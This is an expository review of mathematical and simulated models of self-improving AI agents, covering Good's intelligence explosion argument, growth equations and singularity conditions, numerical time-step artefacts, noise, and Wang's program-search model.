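# Simulating AI capability growth with models of self-improving agents

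## What these simulations are and where the idea came from

Simulations of self-improving agents are computer models in which an artificial agent changes itself or builds a successor to perform better, then repeats the process from its new level. Researchers use them to study the growth regime, the overall shape of the agent's capability over time. Capability may grow by a constant percentage per unit of time (exponential growth), climb in jumps, flatten out, or accelerate so sharply that it reaches infinity at a finite date in the model. Each model represents capability as a number or a set of skills, and different models measure quite different things. Most are toy models, which are deliberately simple and meant to show how a mechanism works rather than to predict dates. The question they address began as a verbal argument, before anyone built the models.

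### Good's argument and the missing curve

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He had already written of an "explosion" in an IBM research report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), but that version required only a machine good enough to design a better one.

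The 1965 paper contains some numerical guesses but no growth rate. Good thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. He declined to guess even the design principles of the later machines.

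As the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the text leaves implicit the step from one better machine to a long series of them. The argument's premises provide only that each machine designs a better one, which doesn't determine how much capability grows over the series. Suppose the first machine has capability 100 on some scale. If every generation adds 10 points, the tenth successor reaches 200. If every generation adds 10 per cent, it reaches about 259. If the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is half the one before, it reaches just under 120, and no later successor gets past 120.

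These figures also count generations, not years. Ord calls the time taken by one trip round the improvement loop the generation time. If each trip takes a year, the rule that adds 10 points gives a straight line. If the first trip takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many trips fit into two years, and the same rule gives growth past every finite level before the two years are up.

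The philosopher David Chalmers tried to close the gap with an extra premise, his proportionality thesis. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) summarises it as the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation. If so, a system that can build a slightly better one leads, by mathematical induction, to superintelligence after enough generations. But one can just as easily assume the opposite. In Nick Bostrom's account of the explosion, the growth of intelligence depends on the effort put into improvement and on "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to being improved. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) works through a case that Bostrom left out, in which recalcitrance rises with intelligence just as the effort does. Growth then becomes approximately linear over time.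 The paper rightly does not treat this as a decisive objection to an explosion, since it shows only that the same account of feedback is compatible with both outcomes.

Sixty years after Good, the question is still open. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues consider what happens if effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) keeps growing exponentially. They conclude that the capabilities of leading AI systems might grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between. Recursive improvement could make growth faster than exponential for a while, until frictions slow it and the curve becomes S-shaped. They regard the point at which those frictions would set in as unknown.

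### Kraikivski's proposal

Good's intelligence explosion starts once a machine surpasses people. John von Neumann also described a threshold, in a book on self-reproducing automata published in 1966. He wrote that the process by which automata build other automata degenerates below a critical size and can become explosive above it. Nobody knew where such a threshold lay. Yampolskiy speculated that it was about human level, though he could not rule out a lower one.

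*Seeding the Singularity for A.I* (Kraikivski, 2019) set the starting point far lower. Pavel Kraikivski, a systems biologist at Virginia Tech, proposed to test whether machine intelligence can grow on its own from roughly the level of a bacterium, or "microbial intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to turn perceived information into knowledge and skills, and to use them to adapt when circumstances change. Bacteria do fairly well by that standard, and he thought that the machine-learning programs of 2019 could not match them. In his test, people would supply only the initial rules and computing resources, and the agents would need to learn, acquire new skills and replicate.

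In this scheme, learning means that a program modifies itself when it receives more data. Artificial neural networks do this by adjusting the strengths of the connections between their nodes, so Kraikivski regarded this part as already available. The limitation was that a network that learns to sort images gets better at that task but does not search for new methods to solve other kinds of problems.

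He added the acquisition of new skills to fill that gap. In nature, new abilities often come from rare favourable mutations or from an exchange of genetic material between organisms. Programs could instead treat the functions they already have as building blocks, trade them with other programs and combine them. A block might be as small as one artificial neuron or as large as a complete machine-learning method. In one of his examples, a one-layer network gains more layers and can then learn more complex features. He also imagined a program that first learns to write "if-then" statements and apply rules of logic, and can then code and develop itself.

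A program that replicates itself, sometimes with changes, becomes a varied population whose members evolve separately, as small programs in digital-evolution experiments had done since the 1990s. Kraikivski pointed to computer viruses and worms, with their harmful parts removed, as proof that the technique works. Their copying resembles asexual reproduction, and he suggested that two programs could also combine their functions in a joint offspring. He also proposed that a program could duplicate one of its functions and alter the copy, much as some spare genes survive and take on new functions after a whole genome duplicates.

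In the usual picture of the singularity, the slope of the intelligence curve increases without limit as some date approaches. Kraikivski thought it was not obvious that this would ever happen, and sketched an alternative in which growth comes in jumps separated by periods of stagnation. He described this as several singularities at different times, which fits a definition based on slope but not the stricter one, in which capability itself goes to infinity. He thought simulation suited the question because modelling often reveals counter-intuitive behaviour in complex systems and lets researchers explore every regime and the influence of each parameter.

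The paper proposes such simulations but runs none. It contains no program, precise growth rule or scale for measuring intelligence capacity, so its regimes are hypothetical. Kraikivski is also inconsistent about the kind of test he wants. In some passages he wants a computational model of growing intelligence. In others he wants actual machine-learning programs that can add functions and copy themselves without full human control, which would be riskier and yield a different kind of evidence. In either case, a negative result would be hard to interpret. Agents might stall because growth from a microbial start is impossible, or merely because someone chose poor rules.

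### The parts of a simulation

To simulate a self-improving agent, a modeller must specify details that a verbal proposal can leave out. For example, an agent might start with a capability of 100 and try one change to itself at each step. Each change has a one in five chance of raising its capability by 10 per cent; otherwise, its capability stays the same.

The number 100 is the *state*, which is everything the model records about the agent at one moment. Richer models store a design, a list of skills or a whole population. The *update rule* describes what happens at each step to turn the present state into the next one. "One in five" and "10 per cent" are *parameters*, numbers that the modeller sets before the start and can change between experiments. *Randomness* comes from a draw at each step that determines whether the change succeeds. Applying the rule for, say, 200 steps makes one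 *run*, which produces one curve.

A single run can mislead. In this example, about one gain in nine is followed by at least ten steps with no change, so the curve rises in jumps separated by flat stretches, some of them long. Someone who saw only one run might report jumps separated by stagnation, even though the rule contains only chance and a constant percentage gain. The average over many runs rises smoothly by 2 per cent a step. Researchers therefore repeat the run hundreds or thousands of times with fresh random draws (a Monte Carlo simulation) and look at the spread of results. Then they change one parameter or one part of the rule and repeat the process. For instance, they might let the chance of success fall as capability rises and see whether the average curve levels off. Researchers learn most from comparing runs, because the modeller built the original curve's growth into the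 rule.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) includes a small simulation of this kind. Its agents search through a technology tree, a network in which some discoveries are prerequisites for others. When an agent confirms a "gateway" discovery, it can test hypotheses it could not reach before, which is the model's simplified version of recursive self-improvement. Enlarging the problem lengthened the timeline for all agents alike and left the relative advantage of intelligence unchanged. Prerequisites made finishing times more variable for highly intelligent agents, whose total time depends on a few key steps. They made almost no difference to the least intelligent agents, which spend most of their time ruling out noise. The paper presents the simulation as a check on qualitative predictions, not as a replica of real AI dynamics.

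The state is hard to choose. Ord finds it "remarkably unclear" what the capability variable in growth models should represent, since there is no agreed measure of intelligence. Some recent models use computational efficiency instead. That makes the mathematics workable, but the amount of AI labour is then what explodes, and the intelligence of each system may not change at all.

### What counts as self-improvement

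A modeller also has to decide what kind of change to itself the agent can make. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts self-changing software into three levels:

- Self-modification alters the code without improving it. Virus writers use it to hide copies from detection software, and software companies use it to hinder reverse engineering.
- Self-improvement makes the program perform better but is unlikely to change its basic method. Genetic algorithms, which tune a program's parameters through rounds of variation and selection against a score, belong here.
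- Recursive self-improvement requires that the program also get better at getting better. Such a program could replace its original method with a completely different one, and do so more than once.

Ordinary, non-recursive self-improvement tends to reach a limit. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that optimises other programs for speed and then takes its own source code as input. As an illustration, the first pass might yield a gain of 20 per cent and the second 3 per cent, with no gain left after a few more passes. Buying extra hardware, such as more memory, does not make a system recursive either, although engineering a faster type of memory would count.

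He adds that a truly recursive system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns. Including this in the definition assumes too much, because whether returns diminish is one of the things simulations should be used to test. A safer definition requires only that each gain also makes the system better at finding the next one. The gains may still shrink if they become harder to find.

Current usage is often looser. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), a survey, applies the term to any process in which an AI system helps modify itself, keeps the changes and uses the revised system from then on. This would include an AI system whose gains eventually stopped, like the optimiser's. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), which covers 1,250 papers, makes a distinction closer to Yampolskiy's, between bounded self-refinement, which converges and is already practised in industry,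 and open-ended recursive self-improvement.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets Good's idea as a feedback process in technological development that AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure can sustain together, so the "self" that improves doesn't have to be one program. A simulation may have to represent all of these as a single agent, which simplifies the process considerably.

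### Equations, simulated agents and real programs

Three kinds of research share this vocabulary, and it is easy to take a result from one for a result from another.

An equation model gives the speed of capability growth as a formula, usually one that depends on the present level of capability, without simulating what individual agents do. Ray Solomonoff wrote equations of this kind for an intelligence explosion in 1985, and many recent versions adapt economists' theories of growth. Equations can show what follows from an assumption. Ord proves, for example, that a step-by-step loop whose generation time never falls below some minimum cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains. Data are needed to tell whether AI research fits that description, so calibrated models take their parameters from measurements or expert estimates. Their forecasts are only as reliable as those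 parameters and the choice of formula.

In a simulation with agents in an artificial world, the modeller specifies what the agents can do, such as test a design, combine two skills or make a copy. The capability curve results from many of these actions and is not set in advance. A set of runs can therefore show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, and how reliably it does so. The runs are poor evidence of how fast or how far capability would grow in reality, because the modeller also chose how many discoveries the world holds and how hard they are to find, and a simulation step does not correspond to any particular number of months.

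Experiments with real programs that rewrite themselves provide a different kind of evidence from simulations. In *Hyperagents* (2026), agents modify their own code to produce new agents, which go into an archive with their scores on tasks such as grading Olympiad-level mathematics. The paper concludes from a qualitative analysis of the code changes that the system was improving its own ability to improve. Yampolskiy wrote in 2015 that no working recursively self-improving software was known to exist; whether that is still true depends a good deal on how recursive self-improvement is defined. An experiment like this can show that a mechanism works in real software, on tasks whose difficulty the experimenters did not simply assume, but only for one system, one set of tasks and one budget.

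*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a self-modifying coding agent gets strictly diminishing returns as long as the set of changes it can reach stays fixed and quality has an upper bound. If the set expands, runaway growth is possible. Early scores may rise in much the same way in both cases, so they are weak evidence about the long run. Checking that the underlying model's parameters are frozen is not enough to show that the set is fixed, because the agent can still rewrite the prompts, tools and other code around the model.

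## How the growth rule sets the shape of the curve

The simplest models of a self-improving agent leave out designs, skills and populations. They consist of an equation that gives the speed of growth at every level of capability. With A for capability and t for time, most modellers choose a power law:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and the constant k scales that speed. The exponent r sets how strongly capability feeds back on its own growth. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r, which is about 1.4 if r is 0.5, exactly 2 if r is 1, and about 2.8 if r is 1.5. Economists derive r from assumptions about how quickly research uses up the easy ideas, but a given value of r has the same effect on the curve however it was derived.

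### From slow growth to infinity

The percentage growth rate is the speed divided by A, or kA^(r − 1). If r is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential but never stops. If r is 1, the rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the rate rises with A, so growth is hyperbolic and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so every curve initially grows at 10 per cent per unit of time. The solutions are (1 + 0.05t)² for r = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for r = 1 and 1/(1 − 0.05t)² for r = 1.5.

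| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

At t = 5, the highest curve is only 14 per cent above the lowest. The hyperbolic curve becomes infinite at t = 20, but at t = 15 it has reached only 16.

With r = 1.5, A reaches infinity in a finite time because each fourfold increase takes half as long as the one before. A goes from 1 to 4 in 10 units of time, from 4 to 16 in 5, and from 16 to 64 in 2.5, and the times for infinitely many such increases add up to only 20 units. With r = 1, every fourfold increase takes about 14 units, and with r = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before.

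The power law reaches infinity in finite time even when its exponent is only slightly above 1. The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved it with k = 1 and a starting value of 1. The curve reaches infinity at t = 1 with an exponent of 2, at t = 10 with an exponent of 1.1 and at t = 100 with an exponent of 1.01. The singularity moves later as the exponent approaches 1 and disappears only when the exponent reaches 1. A distant singularity also has little effect on early growth. With k = 0.1 and an exponent of 1.1, the curve reaches infinity at t = 100, but at t = 19 it is at 8.2, not far above the exponential's 6.7.

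Exponential growth therefore requires r to be exactly 1. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes an argument by the economists Hakenes and Irmen that this is the only acceptable case. If r is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite future date, and if r is below 1, knowledge must have started from zero at a finite past date, as the r = 0.5 curve above does at t = −20. They considered both implausible. Sandberg objects that the argument requires a highly simplified equation to hold for all time. The equation could instead fit well for a while and then stop applying, with the predicted infinity marking the point by which factors outside the equation must take over. This objection seems right, since exponential growth could not continue forever in a world of limited resources either, yet people still accept it as a description of shorter periods.

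### Ceilings

One thing that could take over is a ceiling. The usual way to add one is to multiply the speed by a factor that shrinks to zero as A approaches some maximum K:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

This is logistic growth, which follows an S-shaped curve. With k = 0.1, a starting value of 1 and a ceiling of 100, A reaches 6.3 at t = 19, which is hard to distinguish from the 6.7 that exponential growth without a ceiling would give. A passes 50 at about t = 46, where growth is fastest. By t = 80 it has levelled off at 97, while the exponential would be near 3,000. Sandberg gives a reason to expect knowledge to grow this way. If the universe contains a finite number of useful facts, new ones get harder to find as fewer remain. In such a model, "singularity" could only refer to the midpoint, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow.

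The same factor keeps a hyperbolic curve from reaching infinity. With r = 1.5 and a ceiling of 1,000, A is still about 4 at t = 10. It then reaches 232 at t = 19, 500 at t = 19.6 and 990 at t = 21.2, a 250-fold rise in about 11 units of time. Growth below a ceiling can therefore still be dramatic, depending on how high the ceiling is.

Ord lists several places where the limit on AI capability might lie. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Before reaching that limit, an AI system might reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. It might also stall earlier because of flaws in the system that started the process. Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue until it produced something perfectly rational or all-knowing.

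Other limits cap how fast A can rise. If the cap is a fixed amount per year, a runaway curve straightens into a rising line. If it is a fixed percentage per year, the curve settles into an exponential.

### The condition for a singularity

Ord writes the growth rule as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function, not just a power law, and works out which functions lead to singular growth. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. If the integral is finite and f stays positive throughout, A becomes infinite after that amount of time. *A Priori Adaptive Numerical Methods for Estimating Blow-up Times of Autonomous ODEs* (Hoel and Meo, 2026) starts from the same integral, which also applies to runaway processes in physics and biology.

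For a power law, the integral is finite exactly when r is above 1, so any power law that grows faster than exponentially has a singularity. Growth can also be super-exponential without a singularity, as in Ord's example, f(A) = A log(A). Its percentage growth rate, log(A), increases without limit, but the integral is infinite. The solution is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent grows exponentially, and it is finite at every date.

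Moravec's version, A(1 + log A), can start from 1, which makes it easy to compare with the earlier curves. With k = 0.1 it reaches 5.6 at t = 10, 33 at t = 15 and 295 at t = 19. It stays ahead of the hyperbolic curve with r = 1.5 until shortly before t = 19. At t = 20 the hyperbolic curve is infinite and Moravec's is at 595. Moravec's curve has no singularity, though it passes 190 million by t = 30. Squaring the factor 1 + log A produces a singularity at t = 10.

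The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the A log(A) rule because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord suggests the rule could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of A, because researchers benefit slightly from each other's results. Their total contribution would then be proportional to A log(A). Ord considers this plausible but fragile, since duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could slow growth enough that the rule no longer holds.

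A rising percentage growth rate does not therefore prove that a singularity is coming. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential, but the measure would never become infinite. The integral also depends on f at every level up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range cannot show whether there will be a singularity without an assumption about f outside that range.

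### Computers that speed up their own development

Two early models show how a feedback loop can produce an exponent above 1 without anyone choosing it directly.

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each unit of "world knowledge" multiplies computer speed by a constant factor. If a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers produce all the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed V, then V grows at a rate of V². This is the power law with r = 2, so a singularity follows. If people and computers both contribute, V grows at a rate of V + V². The V term dominates while computers are slow and the V² term dominates when they are fast, so the curve begins as an exponential and ends as a hyperbola.

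Moravec thought the link between knowledge and speed was too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. He then assumed a weaker link, with computer speed proportional to knowledge, and growth became exponential. But if the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge and the model again produces a singularity.

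*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) presents the earlier model, which tracks the size of the computer science community, including both human and artificial members, and the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. The community grows at a rate equal to spending on AI multiplied by computing power per dollar. The percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years with a community of size 1 and every two years with a community of size 2.

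Once the community is large, it grows at a speed proportional to the square of its size, so again r = 2. Spending of 1 means that a year's budget at the starting price would buy capacity equal to the whole human community. At that level, the model reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With spending of 0.1 it takes 11.11 years, and with 0.01 it takes 21.51, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show where equations break down, and that the most vulnerable part of his equations was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He expected growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years.

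### When improvement comes in steps

These equations treat improvement as continuous, so a gain in capability immediately raises the speed of growth. A real AI system has to finish designing, training or testing its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord therefore replaces the continuous equation with a sequence of steps, in which each cycle of self-improvement adds f(A) to A.

A minimum generation time rules out a singularity because only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability. The rule f(A) = A², which gives hyperbolic growth in continuous time, gives double-exponential growth when applied in equal time steps. Super-exponential growth without a singularity is a narrow special case among smooth equations, but it is the normal result when generations have a minimum length.

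Singular growth is still possible if the generation time shrinks. Ord illustrates this with a simplified form of Solomonoff's loop, in which AI does all the research that keeps computers improving. The first doubling of computer speed takes 2 years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so speed doubles infinitely many times within 4 years. Ord says this would not happen in practice because faster chips have needed ever more researchers and money, factories take time to build, and physics limits how fast a computer can be.

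By his theorem, growth is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains in A add up to infinity. Both conditions must hold, however large the gains or short the times. Suppose the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. The times shrink, but their sum still grows without limit, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/n to A. The times add up to about 100.6 and the gains add up to infinity, so the growth is singular.

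Whether a curve is classed as singular may be a poor guide to its near-term growth. In this example, the non-singular process starts at A = 1 and goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and its fourth trip produces a 620-digit number, all within 2.1 units of time. The singular process has gained about 2 points by then, and about 70 by the halfway point at t = 50. Ord acknowledges that his categories describe behaviour at infinity and may not apply neatly to a process that stops at some finite level. For anyone worried about the next few years, the size of the early gains could matter far more than whether the curve is formally singular.

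Generation time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose each trip takes a year and squares A, so that A goes from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. The doubling time falls from a year to six months, then to three months, and continues towards zero. But the generation time is still a year, so A goes through only ten trips in ten years and stays finite.

### The time step in a program

The software that researchers use to run a model can hide a singularity. A program usually follows a smooth equation by calculating the speed at the current level, applying it for a short interval, updating A and repeating. For the rule with r = 1.5 and k = 0.1, a program with an interval of 1 gives 34 at t = 19, where the exact answer is 400, and 53 at t = 20, where the exact answer is infinite. Its value reaches about 5,900 at t = 25 and becomes too large for standard double-precision arithmetic at t =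 38. A researcher might conclude from this output that the rule has no singularity, or that it has one at t = 38.

Hoel and Meo explain that the stepped curve lags because each step uses the speed at its beginning, which is the lowest in the interval if speed rises with A. They remedy this by shortening the steps as the curve steepens. *The Fujita exponent for finite difference approximations* (2024) uses a simple scheme for power laws, in which each step is just long enough for A to grow by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 10, the first step in the example again lasts 1 unit, but later steps shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, and the program has a singularity at t = 21.5. If it is 1, the singularity comes at t = 20.15. The same equation therefore produces a singularity with shrinking steps but not with equal ones, as Ord's theorem implies.

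Solomonoff's figures may contain a small error of this kind. The exact integral for his equation gives about 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38 years, each roughly a tenth of a year earlier than the date he reported. Calculating in steps would make the dates too late.

Too long a step can also create a regime that the equation doesn't have. In the logistic example, where k is 0.1, the equation's solution approaches the ceiling smoothly. With a fixed step of between 20 and 30 units, the simulated A overshoots the ceiling and keeps swinging around it. With longer steps, the swings typically grow until A turns negative and falls towards minus infinity.

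Whether a fixed time step is a mistake depends on what it represents. If it is only a way to compute the curve, the modeller should shorten it until the curve stops changing, and use shrinking steps near a suspected singularity. If it represents the real time needed to build and test a successor, shortening it changes the model, and the absence of a singularity is a legitimate result. Readers can't interpret the curve unless the modeller says which the step represents.

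### Four phases of an explosion

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall arbitrarily close to zero. Some improvement loops, such as developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, take decades. Designing a better training process takes months, and rewriting the code around a model can take seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same.

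With a floor under the generation time, and a constant percentage gain from each trip, he expects an explosion to have four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. The percentage growth rate per year rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and capability grows exponentially again, now at machine speed.
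4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose that each trip raises A by 10 per cent, that the first takes a year, and that each later trip is 10 per cent shorter than the one before. With no minimum trip time, the times add up to 10 years, at which point A is infinite. If no trip can take less than a tenth of a year, the super-exponential phase ends after 22 trips, at about year 9, with A at 8 times its starting value. By year 10, A is about 19 times its starting value. It then grows by roughly 160 per cent a year, compared with 10 per cent at the start.

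The shape of the curve depends heavily on the assumption that each trip yields a constant percentage gain. If each trip instead added a fixed amount, growth at the floor would be linear. Ord regards the constant percentage as quite plausible but does not derive it from evidence. He also points out that growth need not be super-exponential to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the curve otherwise kept its shape, we would see a decade of progress every year.

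### What noise does

Real research has lucky and unlucky periods, which smooth equations leave out. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, added them to a two-stage model. While people are the better engineers, AI capability grows exponentially. Once AI surpasses them, its capability A grows at a rate of kA², where k is a constant. Measuring capability by processor speed, and assuming that people were 100 times ahead in 2019, he calculated about ten years of exponential growth followed by two of hyperbolic growth, with a singularity around 2030. He called the date a lower bound and noted that equal computing power would not make AI as intelligent as people.

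For the second stage he added random shocks, proportional to A² and scaled by a volatility σ, and ran Monte Carlo simulations of 200 periods. With k and σ both at 0.05, some runs exploded after about 26 periods, others after 85 or 180, and some not at all. With k = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, he showed growth that had not exploded after 200 periods, although the equation without noise reaches infinity after 100. He concluded that high volatility can effectively cancel a singularity. At moderate volatility, the hyperbolic curve could look exponential.

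Kendiukhov's algebra contains an explanation for the cancelled explosions. On the scale −1/A, the average upward push is k − σ²A, which becomes negative once A exceeds k/σ². This threshold is A = 20 in the first set of runs and A = 1 in the second, so a run in the second set that starts at A = 1 begins with no average upward push. Feller's test, a standard criterion for equations of this type, shows that the exact equation never reaches infinity with any volatility above zero. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the explosions in his noisy runs are not mathematically infinite, but treats very large ones as equivalent in practice.

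The time step complicates the comparison. For k = 0.05, he reports that the model without noise reaches its singularity in 25 periods. The exact answer for a start at A = 1 is 20, and a program that advanced one period at a time would give about 25. Steps of that length would also distort the noisy runs. At A = 1,000, a typical shock over one period would be 50,000, enough to start an explosion that might not occur under the exact equation.

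The result also depends heavily on the form of the noise. Shocks proportional to A² grow much faster than capability, and Kendiukhov offers no evidence that setbacks in AI research behave this way. If the shocks are instead proportional to A, a hyperbolic curve can still reach infinity, and an exponential curve stays exponential, though its typical growth rate falls from k to k − σ²/2.

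## Agents that search for a better version of themselves

A modeller can create a set of possible designs, give each a score, and let an agent search for a design that scores better than its own. Researchers call this set a search landscape, in which each design is a location and its score is the height of the ground there. The shape of the capability curve then depends on where the good designs are and how the agent searches, rather than on a growth rate chosen by the modeller.

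### Programs that write programs

Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, starts with a finite set of programs, one of which is the current program. At each step the current program writes a program from the set. If the new program has a better score, it becomes the current program. Otherwise the current program tries again.

Each program writes other programs at random, with fixed probabilities that don't depend on what happened earlier in the search. The model is therefore a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Programs differ only in these probabilities, so a program's capability here is just how good it is at writing other programs.

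Wang's example has four programs, and the target is p1. The search stops there, so p1's own probabilities don't matter.

| Current program | Writes p1 | Writes p2 | Writes p3 | Writes p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p2 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| p3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| p4 | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% |

The score of a program is the number of steps that a search starting from it needs, on average, to reach p1, so a low score is good. This definition looks circular. The number of steps depends on which replacements the rule accepts, and the rule accepts replacements according to their scores. Wang gets round the problem by working outwards from the target, much as route-planning software finds the shortest path to a destination:

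- p1 is the target, so its score is 0.
- p2 writes p1 three times out of four. When it writes p3 instead, the rule rejects p3 and p2 tries again. Its score is 1/0.75, or 4/3.
- p3 finishes a quarter of the time and hands over to p2 a quarter of the time. In the other half of cases it writes itself or p4, and nothing changes. Its score S satisfies S = 1 + 0.25 × 4/3 + 0.5 × S, which gives 8/3.
- p4 can't write p1 at all. It takes 1/0.58 steps, about 1.72, to write p2, which then needs another 4/3. Its score is about 3.06.

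Wang proves that this method always produces consistent scores, meaning that a program with a better score reaches the target sooner on average.

In this example, p3 guesses at random. If it could never hand over to another program, it would need 4 steps on average to hit p1. Handing over to p2 cuts the average to 8/3, so self-improvement saves a third of the time. Even p4 averages fewer than 4 steps, although it can never write the target itself and would score zero on a test of that ability alone.

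### A million programs

Wang then simulated larger sets, doubling the size from 2 programs up to 2^20 (1,048,576), with ten random sets of each size. The starting program writes every program in the set with equal probability. Each of the others can write only 10 to 100 programs, picked at random and given random weights.

The expected number of steps to the target rose by roughly the same amount each time the set doubled, so it grew with the logarithm of the number of programs. A straight line fitted to the results had an R-squared of 0.983, where 1 is a perfect fit. Wang also ran the search itself 100 times on one set of 2^20 programs, and every run reached the target. Blind guessing in a set of that size would take about a million steps on average.

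Much of this speed comes from the way he drew the programs. Each one can write about 55 others on average, from anywhere in the set, so about 55 programs can write the target directly, about 3,000 can write one of those 55, and roughly 166,000 are three links away. Nearly all of the million programs are within four links of the target. A set 55 times as large would need only one more link, and the number of attempts per link does not depend on the size of the set.

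Suppose instead that the programs stood in a line and each could write only its two neighbours, with equal probability. Even with perfect scores, a search from the far end of a line of 2^20 programs would take about 2.1 million steps, and doubling the length of the line would double the number of steps. The logarithmic search time therefore depends on the set having plenty of shortcuts. An agent that edits its own code a few lines at a time may have far fewer shortcuts.

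Whether growth in these runs looks exponential or linear also depends on the measure plotted. Wang plotted the current program's rank among all the programs and found that it improved exponentially until some of the runs began to finish. The program's score improves linearly in the same runs, because it is the expected number of steps left, which by definition falls by an average of one per step. On either measure, a single run improves in jumps, because it keeps its current program until it finds a better one.

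### What it costs to know which version is better

Wang raises the main objection to the model himself. He computed all the scores before the search began, which takes longer than checking every program in the set to find the best one. The logarithm counts only the steps of the search, not the work of scoring the programs. For 2^20 programs, the calculation involves about 58 million probabilities. It also starts from the target, so whoever does it must already know what the search is supposed to find. The simulation shows that a perfect judge could guide an agent along a short route through such a set, but not that an agent could find the route.

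Wang suggests two ways to score a program without examining every other program. The first is to give it a design task with a checkable result and measure how well it does. The second, more rigorous way is to have the program reason about its own future behaviour, including its later rewrites. He describes this as an open and challenging problem. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a system of coding agents that modify their own code, uses a method close to the first. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change will help, but it replaces the proof with tests on coding benchmarks.

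Wang's score measures how soon an agent's line of successors will reach the target, which can be quite different from how well the agent does on a benchmark now. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) report correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 between the benchmark-based measures that earlier systems used and the later success of an agent's descendants. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) found that current scores predicted further improvement worse than random choice on general tasks but much better than random choice on coding tasks.

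One wrong judgement can stop the search. Suppose a benchmark ranks p4 above p2 and p3 in the four-program example, perhaps because p4 is unusually good at the test tasks. A third of the searches that start from p3 will then move to p4 and stay there forever, since p4 can write only itself and p2, and the rule now rejects p2. *EliteTable* (2026) describes a related danger in a program search that keeps a fixed-size table of its best programs. The best recorded score can never fall, but the search may keep only programs that work in similar ways and get stuck at a local optimum, a design that is better than any similar design but not the best overall.

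Random errors in scoring can make a loop accept changes that don't improve the system. Wang left open how his procedure would behave with a noisy score, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out an extreme case. No proposal is better than the starting system, but every score contains an independent random error, and the loop accepts any proposal that beats the current score. The first proposal has a one in two chance of being accepted, the second a one in three chance, and so on, so the loop accepts an average of 2.9 changes in 25 proposals and 6.5 in 1,000.

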